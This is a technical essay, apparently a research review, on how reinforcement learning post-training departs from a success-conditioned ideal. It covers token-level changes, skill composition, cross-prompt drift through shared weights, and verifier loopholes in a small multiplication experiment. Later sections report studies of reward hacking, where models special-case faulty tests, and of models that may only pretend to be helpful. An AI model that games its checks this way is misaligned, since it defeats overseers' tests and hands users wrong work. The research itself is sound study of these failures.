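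The base and RL models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Where they differed substantially, the RL model's most probable token was usually among the base model's top three. At these positions, the base model gave that token a probability below 0.01 in only about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

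A filter could easily find a token with probability 0.01, which appears about once in every 100 visits to that position. But a solution that needed three such tokens would appear only about once in a million samples. Small token-level changes can therefore add up to a solution that filtering would almost never find. This matters less if the base model has an easier route to a correct answer.

Meng and colleagues tested how much the changed tokens matter by swapping them between models. On AIME 2024, inserting an average of 38 SimpleRL tokens into each base response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Matching DAPO's 44% took about 280 tokens, or 8% of the response. Inserting 29 base tokens into SimpleRL responses was enough to lower accuracy to the base model's level.

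The base model can evidently produce most of a solution once the RL model makes the key choices, including where to intervene and what to write there. That doesn't show that the base model would make those choices itself.

Sparse changes also don't mean that a policy is close to p*. The KL divergence of p* from the base policy, summed over every position in the response, is log(1/Z), which is only 2.5 nats for a problem with a pass rate of 0.08. A policy that makes large changes at dozens of positions has moved further from the base policy than conditioning on success requires, even if it always picks tokens that were plausible under the base model.

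### A change in the first two tokens

In some models, most of the change from RL comes at the start of the response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a period with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". These two tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version.

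After RL, the model produced this opening on its own with probability 0.65, up from 0.14. The base and RL models' predictions differed most at the first two positions and were similar afterwards. When the base model continued openings written by the RL model, it matched the RL model's accuracy.

The ability came from earlier training. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. After Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, its accuracy when responses started with "Chicken" rose from 2% to 37%.

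Filtering could easily have supplied these solutions, because the base model already used the opening in about one response in seven. By a rough estimate from Bayes' rule, for a prompt that matches the average figures, conditioning on success would raise the opening's probability under p* to 0.14 × 0.78/0.42, or 0.26, and make every continuation succeed. RL instead raised the opening's probability to 0.65 and left the continuations much as they were.

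Repeated filtering could have a similar effect. As in the earlier proof example, if the continuations don't improve, each round multiplies the odds of the better opening by the ratio of the success rates, here about 2.2. Three rounds would raise that opening's probability from 0.14 to roughly 0.63.

### Building new skills from old ones

Controlled tasks, unlike mathematics benchmarks, can show exactly what a model knew before RL, because the experimenters choose what it learns beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of invented string functions and then trained it with RL on problems that applied two functions in sequence. Accuracy rose from near zero to 30% on unseen three-function problems and reached 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them.

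This can happen without adding anything new, as a calculation shows. Suppose the base model gets each step of a problem right 10% of the time. It then solves two-step problems 1% of the time and four-step problems once in 10,000 attempts. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves four-step problems 66% of the time, even though it may never have sampled a correct four-step solution during training. Its successes on two-step problems have moved it towards p* on four-step problems.

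Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar benefit with questions about invented people. Each question required the model to combine facts memorized in training with facts given in the prompt. One version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B first learned the two skills separately, from worked answers, and was then trained on combined questions with GRPO. It stayed well ahead of its pre-RL checkpoint even at k = 512. Another version learned from worked answers to combined questions before RL, and its pre-RL checkpoint caught up by k = 32.

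The lasting gap shows that RL reached answers that a filter with 512 samples per question would have missed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to a new mechanism that the starting model lacks, but the gap can't establish this. The starting model may still have a pass rate of 0.5% on a question it fails in all 512 samples. p* would always pass on such a question, so it would produce a gap too.

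In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that they describe as in tension with the string-function results. Using arithmetic with eleven disguised numbers, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve individual problems, then ran GRPO on chains of three to five problems, but accuracy didn't improve. When the earlier training also included chains of two problems, GRPO produced a large gain on the longer chains.

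Their other experiments also suggest that RL improves a model's choice between methods it has already learned more readily than it produces new ones. In some problems the model had to find the result of a calculation, and in others its unknown starting number. Before RL on longer calculations, each model learned to work forwards, backwards or both ways. The model that had learned both methods then learned which to use, and its accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. The model that had learned only the forward method stayed at about 11% on the problems that suit the backward one.

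That 11% is close to the 9% expected from random guessing. Most of p* on these problems may therefore be lucky guesses. If so, both RL and filtering would have had few sound solutions to learn from.

### What separates the results

The starting skills and the problems used for RL both matter:

| Study | Learned before RL | Practised with RL | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Chen and colleagues | Single functions | Two functions | Three functions: near 0% to 30% |
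| Cheng and colleagues | Both skills, separately | Combined questions | Still ahead at k = 512 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Combined questions | Combined questions | Base catches up by k = 32 |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Chains of 3–5 | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems and chains of 2 | Chains of 3–5 | Large gain |

Training a model on individual skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on correct solutions to three-step string problems, after which it solved 4.8% of unseen four-step problems. RL on single steps raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of RL on three-step problems instead raised it to 42.6%. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these rarely carried over to problems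 requiring two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

The model must also succeed often enough to learn. This may explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues disagree with Yuan, Chen and colleagues, since the string-function model was trained on chains of two functions, whereas the arithmetic model had to start with chains of at least three problems. Starting from the same arithmetic model and running RL on two-problem chains would test this explanation.

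In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that early successes matter. On string problems with four nested steps, RL alone stayed below 3% when correct samples were rare. They then had the model solve the component problems separately, combined its answers into targets for the full problems, and briefly fine-tuned it on them. RL after this fine-tuning reached about 50–61%. The targets came from the model's own answers, but sampling directly on the full problems would seldom have produced them.

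RL doesn't always extend a skill, even when the prerequisites are in place. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised training determined how well its models combined operations, and that GRPO and PPO maintained this ability without extending it. Problems that need a different kind of solution seem even harder. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL on programs that simulate moving objects transferred to new combinations that the model had almost never solved before, but accuracy stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

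### Filtering with the same fresh samples

In principle, filtering has everything these gains depend on. Kong and colleagues give two conditions for RL to reinforce a useful step: the current policy sometimes takes the step, and taking it makes success more likely. Their formula for the increase in the step's probability is Bayes' rule applied to successful samples, so it describes filtering equally well.

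Filtering did worse than RL in the string-function experiment. Yuan, Chen and colleagues also trained a model by RFT on the two-function problems, and it did not generalize to longer chains. The instructions for their code, *RL Compositionality*, describe dividing the problems into chunks and collecting new samples for each chunk in turn, so the RFT baseline seems to have had some fresh samples, but probably not at every update. Running RAFT++ on these problems would be a fairer test of filtering, because it collects new samples for every batch.

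In the experiments in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), RFT produced many shortcuts, often invalid ones, while RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. RFT's infrequent sampling could cause this difference. If a model uses a shortcut and a sound method equally often, and they succeed 30% and 90% of the time, the shortcut still makes up 25% of the training set after one round of filtering. Two more rounds reduce its share to under 4% if the success rates stay the same. RL repeats this selection in small steps throughout training.

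Samineni and colleagues' Countdown results show that filtering with fresh samples can work even when a model starts with very few successes. Both models went from solving almost no problems to solving about half after training only on correct samples. Part of that gain may have come from learning the answer format, but the models learned the format from their own rare successes, without any penalty for failures.

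## How shared weights move a network away from the per-prompt ideal

The definition of p* treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that rewards an answer to one question therefore also changes the answers to other questions. This is why training on some problems helps with new ones. It can also change the proportions among a prompt's accepted outputs, even when that prompt's own rewards don't favor one accepted output over another.

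### A formula for the drift

Suppose there are N equally weighted prompts, and training follows the gradient of the average pass rate in very small steps. Let V(x′) be the current pass rate on prompt x′, and write the verdict as v(x′, y′), since one output may pass on some prompts and fail on others. The weights then move in the direction

(1/N) Σ E[(v(x′, y′) − V(x′)) ∇ log π(y′|x′)], summed over prompts x′, with y′ sampled from π.

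To find how this changes the log-probability of an output y on prompt x, take the inner product with ∇ log π(y|x):

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ Cov[v(x′, y′), K], summed over prompts x′,

where K is the inner product of ∇ log π(y|x) and ∇ log π(y′|x′), a measure of gradient similarity. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed fine-tuning with this kind of decomposition, and Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, applied it to RL. The covariance form comes from Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*.

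With a pass/fail verifier, each covariance equals

V(1 − V) × (average K with accepted outputs − average K with rejected outputs).

Each prompt therefore raises the probability of y if the gradient of y is more similar to the gradients of the prompt's accepted outputs than to those of its rejected ones. A prompt has no effect if all its outputs pass or all fail. The term for x contains the single-prompt drift described earlier. The terms for the other prompts exist only because the prompts share weights.

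### What gradient similarity measures

Two outputs have similar gradients if a small change to the weights that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. The update has almost no effect on the network's predictions for images of a 0.

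In language models, some of the similarity comes from the last layer. This layer computes next-token scores from features, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Tomihari found that the features of different samples tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 means the same direction). When features are aligned, rewarding a token in one context also raises its score in others, even where it is inappropriate. The rest of the network can counteract this by learning to distinguish the contexts.

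Gradient similarity also depends on correctness. *BPPO* (2026) compares the gradients of 16 solutions to the same grade-school mathematics problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two correct solutions, or two incorrect ones, had much more similar gradients than solutions to different problems did. The similarity between correct and incorrect solutions was low and negative. An output's own prompt therefore probably affects it more than any other single prompt does, but a training set contains thousands of other prompts.

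### Why sharing can work in both directions

Consider a wrong answer h that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. Suppose that h on one prompt has similar gradients to h on every other prompt, and ignore all other similarities. Prompt x′ then changes log π(h|x) in proportion to

π(h|x′) × (v(x′, h) − V(x′)).

On a prompt with pass rate V, training pushes h up with strength 1 − V if h passes and down with strength V if it fails. Suppose h is equally likely on 64 prompts and passes on 48 of them. If every pass rate is 0.5, the total upward push is 48 × 0.5 = 24 and the total downward push is 16 × 0.5 = 8, so h becomes more common. If every pass rate is 0.9, the upward push is 48 × 0.1 = 4.8 and the downward push is 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, so h becomes less common, even on the prompts where it passes.

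In this simplified case, h becomes more likely only if the share of prompts that accept it is greater than the pass rate. More generally, each prompt counts in proportion to how likely h is on that prompt and how similar the gradients are. Since the pass rate rises during training, an answer can gain probability at first and lose it later.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The prompts are the 64 products a × b with a and b from 2 to 9, and the possible outputs are the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong string, called a loophole here.

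The experiment varies how many of the 64 prompts share a loophole, which is a wrong string that the verifier accepts. The settings range from a different loophole for each prompt to a single loophole shared by all 64. The verifier accepts one wrong string per prompt in every setting, so the number of errors it makes stays the same.

The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate a target distribution that contained the correct answer, random strings and a small share of loopholes. This base model answered correctly 44.1% of the time. They then trained it for 400 steps with the Adam optimizer, using exact policy gradients and no KL penalty. They repeated every condition with ten random seeds and chose the smallest learning rate whose final pass rate was within 0.001 of the best.

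The main measure is the loophole's share of accepted probability, averaged over prompts. This share is 0.128 in the base model and remains the same under p* and every KL-regularized optimum p_β, because conditioning on the verdict preserves the proportions among accepted outputs. Since each prompt has only two accepted outputs, any change in the loophole's share is shape divergence.

When each loophole was accepted on only one prompt, the share fell to 0.025 (± 0.005). It rose with the number of prompts that shared a loophole, reaching 0.160 (± 0.050) when all of them did. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 84.0%. Assigning prompts to groups at random gave the same pattern, so the pattern did not depend on which multiplication problems shared a loophole.

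An exact copy of p* would be right 87.2% of the time and return the loophole the other 12.8%. Departing from p* made the trained network more accurate than p* when the loopholes were separate, but slightly less accurate on average when the loophole was shared.

The final share of 0.160 is close to the base model's 0.128, but the network was not close to p*. Large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled in the average share. The ten seeds ended with shares from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. Averaged over prompts, the log-odds of the loophole against the correct answer fell by 3.7, a 40-fold reduction in the odds, but on 16% of prompts the loophole ended up more likely than the correct answer.

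### Separate copies for each prompt

The single-prompt drift also changes the loophole's share, so isolating the effect of sharing requires a control. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the transformer on each prompt, starting every copy from the same base weights. Each prompt's gradients then affect only its own copy, so every cross-prompt term in the formula is zero.

With shared weights, the loophole's share rose by 0.0210 each time the number of prompts on which the verifier accepted it doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.0019, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Sharing weights therefore caused nearly all of the increase.

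Sharing caused only part of the departure from p*. When all prompts accepted the same loophole, the copies still reduced its share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy. When prompts had separate loopholes, the network with shared weights and the copies ended with similar loophole shares. Most of the fall from 0.128 to 0.025 would evidently have happened without sharing, because training favoured the correct answer on prompts where it was already more likely.

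The effect of sharing weights is clearer in the log-odds. Sharing reduced the average odds of a separate loophole to about 37% of their value in the copies, and multiplied the average odds of a universal loophole by about eight.

Another control replaced the transformer with a separate table of adjustable probabilities for each prompt. It began with almost the same distribution as the base model, but at the chosen learning rate the loophole's share rose by about 0.16 regardless of how many prompts accepted it. In both controls, removing the shared weights eliminated the dependence on other prompts, but the two controls still deviated from p*, in opposite directions.

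Direct measurements of the gradients support this explanation. The average cosine similarity between loophole gradients on different prompts was 0.02 when each prompt had its own loophole and 0.29 when all prompts shared one. For correct answers, it was 0.03. A network can produce one fixed string without using the numbers in the prompt, but correct answers depend on those numbers.

### Where the base model makes its mistakes

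In the main experiment, changing the verifier also meant changing the base model's training data. Li and colleagues therefore ran another version with one fixed base model per seed. Each base model gave the same wrong string a similar probability on every prompt, and only the set of prompts on which the verifier accepted that string varied.

Training with shared weights now suppressed the string even when half the prompts accepted it, leaving its share 0.069 lower than under the table of separate probabilities. This fits the formula, because the model often produced the string on prompts that rejected it, which pushed its probability down strongly. In the main experiment, the downward push was weaker because a separate loophole had a probability of about 0.033 on the prompt that accepted it and only 0.005 elsewhere.

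The number of errors in a verifier therefore poorly predicts their effect. Li and colleagues varied the number of accepted wrong strings per prompt and the number of prompts that shared them. The sharing of strings explained 43% of the variation in the log-odds change, and the error rate explained 12%. They also started from a base model with both a universal loophole and separate ones, and compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the universal loophole left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the separate ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. Without shared weights the difference was 6 points, so weight sharing mattered mainly at the higher rate.

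### Learning rates, GRPO and the KL penalty

The learning rate determined whether the loophole's share rose or fell. The table gives the change from the base model, leaving out two settings at which training diverged:

| Training method | Learning rate | Separate loopholes | Universal loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
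| | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Exact gradients, plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

The universal loophole always ended with the larger share, but even separate loopholes could gain share at high learning rates. A rise of 0.869 means almost every accepted output was the loophole, so the network gave the same wrong answer to nearly every multiplication problem.

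The verifier's pass rate would not have revealed this. When the loophole was universal, the pass rate ended above 98% in every row except the last. These networks had almost no leakage, and nearly all their distance from p* was shape divergence.

GRPO used eight samples per prompt. With the learning rate chosen by the same rule as before, the change in the share ranged from −0.103 when the prompts had separate loopholes to +0.663 when they all shared one. It crossed zero when about 27% of the prompts shared a loophole.

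A KL penalty pulled the network back towards the base model's proportions. With separate loopholes and β = 0.3, the loophole's share returned to its starting value, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The theoretical optimum under this penalty, p_β, has an accuracy of about 82% when calculated from the base model's training target, so the penalized run seems to have come close to it, unlike the GRPO run with β = 0.1 on Lean proofs. Accuracy fell because p_β keeps the base model's preference for loopholes on hard prompts and still produces some rejected outputs.

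### The same formula for imitation

RFT changes the weights differently. With unlimited samples and equal weight for every prompt, it follows the gradient of the average log-probability of outputs drawn from p*. Taking the inner product with ∇ log π(y|x), as before, gives

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ E[K], summed over prompts x′, with y′ drawn from p*(·|x′).

In practice, the expectation is an average over a fixed set of accepted samples. If the training set keeps every accepted sample, each prompt's term also has a weight proportional to its base pass rate Z(x′).

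The average of K over the network's own samples is zero, because ∇ log π averages to zero over them. Subtracting this average makes the two methods easier to compare. Write π_A, as earlier, for the current policy restricted to accepted outputs. On each prompt x′, the sum over outputs y′ is then

- for RFT, Σ [p*(y′|x′) − π(y′|x′)] K;
- for policy-gradient RL, V(x′) Σ [π_A(y′|x′) − π(y′|x′)] K.

RFT moves the network towards a fixed distribution, p*, while policy-gradient RL moves it towards its own accepted outputs in the proportions it currently produces them, so the target changes as the network trains.

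For example, suppose p* gives the correct answer a probability of 0.872 and the loophole 0.128. The network has drifted, and now produces the correct answer with probability 0.873, the loophole with 0.027 and rejected outputs with 0.100. The factors that multiply K are:

| Output | p* | Current network | RFT | Policy-gradient RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.872 | 0.873 | −0.001 | +0.087 |
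| Loophole | 0.128 | 0.027 | +0.101 | +0.003 |
| Rejected outputs | 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.090 |

Both methods lower the probability of rejected outputs. RFT moves that probability to the loophole, which the model produces less often than p* would, while policy-gradient RL moves almost all of it to the correct answer. Once every output passes, π_A equals π, so the policy gradient is zero whatever the proportions of loophole and correct answers, but the RFT gradient continues to move those proportions toward p*.

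If the network can represent p* on every prompt at once, p* is the optimum of the RFT loss. At p*, every difference in the RFT formula is zero, so updates from one prompt no longer move the network away from another prompt's target, however similar their gradients are. Before training reaches p*, sharing weights can still distort the proportions, but only to a limited extent. With exact data and small steps, the loss never rises, so the average forward KL divergence from p* never exceeds its starting value, the average of log(1/Z). Unpenalized policy-gradient RL does not limit this divergence.

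A KL penalty also supplies a correction by replacing the verdict v in the covariance with v − β log(π/base), which lowers the score of outputs that have become more common than they were under the base model. At p_β, this adjusted score is the same for every output on a given prompt, so all the covariances are zero, including those between prompts. Sharing weights therefore does not change the target of penalized RL either, provided the network can represent p_β.

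These results describe where ideal training stops, but a real network may not reach that point. The loss may have other points where the gradient is zero. A small training set moves the target away from p*, and repeated rounds of RFT replace p* as the target with the previous network's accepted outputs. If the network can't represent p* on every prompt, the gradients from different prompts can cancel while the distribution for each prompt is still wrong.

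### The missing RFT test

Li and colleagues did not train any of their networks with RFT, and no published study appears to have run this test on a network trained that way. Chaudhry compared RFT and GRPO but did not measure the proportions among accepted outputs.

The base model was also trained to imitate an exact target with shared weights. Its average loophole share was 0.128, close to the target's average of about 0.131. Elsewhere in the study, adjusting the target could equalize the average probabilities of two kinds of loophole but not their probabilities on each prompt, because the shared network could not represent every combination. RFT might likewise preserve the average loophole share while changing it on individual prompts.

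The test would be easy to run because Li and colleagues' experiments need no graphics processors, their code is public, and p* can be computed exactly for all 64 prompts. If the network can represent p*, training on it should keep the loophole's share near 0.128 however many prompts accept the loophole. Replacing p* with a limited number of accepted samples would then show how much of the correction remains in ordinary RFT.

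### Limits of the multiplication study

Each output has only two tokens, so when prompts share a mistake, it is always the same string. In a language model, the shared mistake might be a method of reasoning that leads to different wrong answers. Li and colleagues also planted the loopholes during supervised training rather than letting the policy discover them. Each prompt has only one correct answer, so the study measures competition between right and wrong accepted outputs, not between different correct solutions.

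All the experiments use one small architecture and train on every prompt at every step. They don't test unseen prompts, where the effects of weight sharing determine how well training generalizes.

The rule comparing acceptance with the pass rate is also incomplete, because it includes only the similarity between an answer's gradients and those of the same answer on other prompts. With the measured similarities and probabilities, it predicted the direction of the cross-prompt drift for 93% of the averages taken within each condition and training step, but for only 70% of individual prompts. The effects it left out were about as large as those it included.

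### Cross-prompt effects in larger models

Training a language model on a single problem can change its performance on many others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on one mathematics problem. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. If each problem had its own weights, accuracy on the other problems would not have improved. Part of the gain probably came from better answer formatting, which helps on many problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on one example works only when the model already suits the task, and that gains on one type of logic puzzle did not spread to others.

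The effects can also be harmful. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem raised its success on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16 samples, but its success on a related group of problems fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. This is a single case, but the cross-prompt terms allow this kind of change, and p* would not.

Easy problems can also hold back learning on hard ones. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced the resulting plateaus to shared weights combined with data the agent generates itself. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where training on an easy problem stalled progress on an unrelated hard one. RFT on a fixed set of samples avoids part of this effect, because progress on easy problems doesn't change how many examples come from hard ones.

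In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) collected four base-model solutions to each problem in the training set and measured how GRPO changed their log-probabilities. As accuracy rose, the average log-probability of the correct solutions fell. Correct base-model solutions are samples from p*, so this fall means that the forward KL divergence from p* increased on average, where the average gives more weight to problems that the base model solved more often. Much of the increase is probably shape divergence, since the models were becoming more accurate, although a change in writing style would also increase the divergence.

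Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to interference between problems, but their measurement also includes the drift within each problem. Another pattern they found points more specifically to shared weights. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Initially, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a test set. During training, the models gradually stopped using code on Minerva too. Conditioning on success for each Minerva problem separately would, on average, have made code more common.

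PPO's limit on step size did not prevent such changes. The share of probability ratios outside the permitted range stayed stable in the training batches but grew steadily for the solutions that Nguyen and colleagues tracked. The limit applies only to sampled outputs, and the cross-prompt terms also change outputs outside the batch.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model got wrong with greedy decoding, and added a penalty on KL(base, π), which discourages the network from losing outputs that the base model produces. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after the new method, while pass@1 was about 30% after either method. The penalty supplies a correction that unpenalized policy gradients lack, but the new method also changed the training problems, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty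 contributed.

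## Behaviour that the verifier does not score

A verifier that checks the answer to a mathematics problem does not score the rest of the output, including its tone and any flattery of the user. Training can still change these traits if they are correlated with passing. Under the success-conditioned policy, p*, a trait appears on each prompt exactly as often as it does among the base model's accepted outputs. If training produced p*, developers could learn much about a trained model's character by sampling from the base model and keeping the outputs that pass.

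### The inheritance argument in numbers

Suppose a fraction f of the base model's outputs on a prompt have some trait. Outputs with the trait pass with probability a, and the others pass with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the trait's share under p* is

f a / [f a + (1 − f) b].

If 2% of samples have the trait and 60% of these pass, compared with 30% of the rest, the trait's share among passing samples is 0.012/0.306, or 3.9%. This is almost double the original share, but the trait is still rare. Reward maximization could raise the share to 100%, because all policies that always pass get the same reward.

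Repeated filtering can also raise the trait's frequency far above 3.9%, as in the earlier proof example. If the two success rates stay at 60% and 30%, most outputs have the trait after six rounds.

Even exact conditioning can make a rare trait common when the prompt is hard:

| Share in base model | Pass rate with trait | Pass rate without trait | Share under p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 30% | 2.0% |
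| 2% | 60% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 100% | 30% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 55% |

Conditioning on success multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/Z, where Z is the pass rate, so a trait found in a fraction f of the base model's samples can make up at most f/Z of p*. On a prompt with a pass rate above 0.5, a trait's share can at most double. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, a trait found in 2% of samples could make up all of p*. The fact that p* inherits its behaviour from the base model therefore offers little reassurance about a bad habit that helps on problems the base model rarely solves.

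### The argument in alignment writing

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of KL-regularized RL gave the argument its mathematical basis. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss a broader claim, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictive model conditioned on some observation rather than an agent with goals of its own. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They want to use models that predict what humans would write, so they need to know whether a model still does so after RLHF.

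They also point out that it may be impossible to tell from the reward which condition the model has learned. Rewarding helpfulness could lead it to predict the words of a helpful AI or those of an AI that pretends to be helpful. On the training prompts, p* is unambiguous because it includes both kinds of text in proportion to their base probability times their pass rate. But p* is undefined on prompts without a verifier, where the two conditions could lead to very different behaviour.

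Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a way to think about those other prompts. They propose that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. In the strictest version, fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the model's hypotheses about who is writing. Marks and colleagues think that version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They also expect trained models to resemble their base models less as developers scale up later training.

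Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts a language model's patterns of thought from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that training selects and how likely the pattern was before training. Both factors also appear in Bayes' rule, but the behavioral selection model doesn't require training to stop at p*.

### Three objections

One objection is that real KL penalties are too weak. A reader of the online version of Hubinger and colleagues' work suggested that typical RL might resemble a Bayesian update on a dataset with each example repeated 50 times. This repetition would be harmless with a fixed pass/fail verdict, because repeated conditioning leaves p* unchanged, but it can change the policy substantially when rewards are graded. If a trait found in 2% of outputs adds 0.1 to the reward, the optimal policy shows it 2.2% of the time at β = 1 and 75% of the time at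 β = 0.02, which counts the same evidence 50 times.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that increasing the penalty kept a model's outputs closer to human ones but limited the gain in reward, while removing it had the opposite effect.

Training may also collapse onto a few answers before the penalty has much influence. This happened in Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences, even to a model that could represent p* exactly. After such a collapse, every output has the traits of the winning answer, whatever their share under p*. Hubinger and colleagues accept that collapse departs from conditioning and may be a sign of other departures. They add that it could make a predictive model safer by stopping it from writing things no human would write.

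The target distribution can also be narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the target can favour collapse in common settings, such as when the KL penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal reward. In the pass/fail case, p* is narrow when one correct answer already has nearly all of the probability that the base model gives to accepted answers.

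The third objection is that p* may be the wrong goal. If one answer is best, a user usually wants that answer every time, not a random draw from the acceptable ones. A developer who wants ten different answers could reward variety directly. This is a good argument against treating the base model's proportions as valuable in themselves, but it depends on the reward capturing what the developer wants. When it doesn't, staying near the base model limits how much training can exploit errors in the reward. This protection is partial, because p* still includes every wrong output that the verifier accepts.

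### Honest samples from a dishonest prompt

Filtered imitation targets p* more directly than RL does, so it should be the best test of inheritance. In two experiments, training on filtered data strengthened a trait that the filter had removed. These results seem to contradict the argument, but neither experiment sampled from the base policy on the training prompt.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, which they counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand, which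 left 146 honest examples.

After fine-tuning on these examples without the instruction, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. It hacked less when the instruction stayed in place during training.

p* predicts the second result, because the model was imitating its own honest outputs on the same prompt. In the first, the base policy generated the examples under one prompt, but the network learned to produce them under another. These examples discussed tests more than the model's honest answers to the plain prompt normally would. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong.

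The change of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the training set contained no hacks. A network that fitted the training data exactly, and generalized in the same way to new problems, would never hack. The network must have learned the reasoning more thoroughly than the honest endings. Suppose a model reasons about passing tests in 10% of its outputs and hacks in half of those, so its hack rate is 5%. If training raises the share of such reasoning to 32% and halves the chance that it ends in a hack, the hack rate rises to 8%.

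Results from other models fit this account. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, so the honest endings had more room to reduce it. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the programs alone, so we don't know how much of the effect depends on the reasoning.

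The persona account also explains why the prompt matters. When the prompt tells an assistant to pass the tests, a response that dwells on passing them is unremarkable, but without that instruction, the same response suggests that the assistant cares about the tests for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues describe how training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

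### Traits in another model's data

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) retest an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. For example, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards any response that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining sequences, without the instruction, sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

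The student learns the teacher's distribution, filtered for format. The student's own p* on these prompts would consist of the number sequences it would have written without the instruction. The question about animals has no verifier, so p* implies nothing about the answer. Any change in that answer has to come from weights that the two kinds of prompt share.

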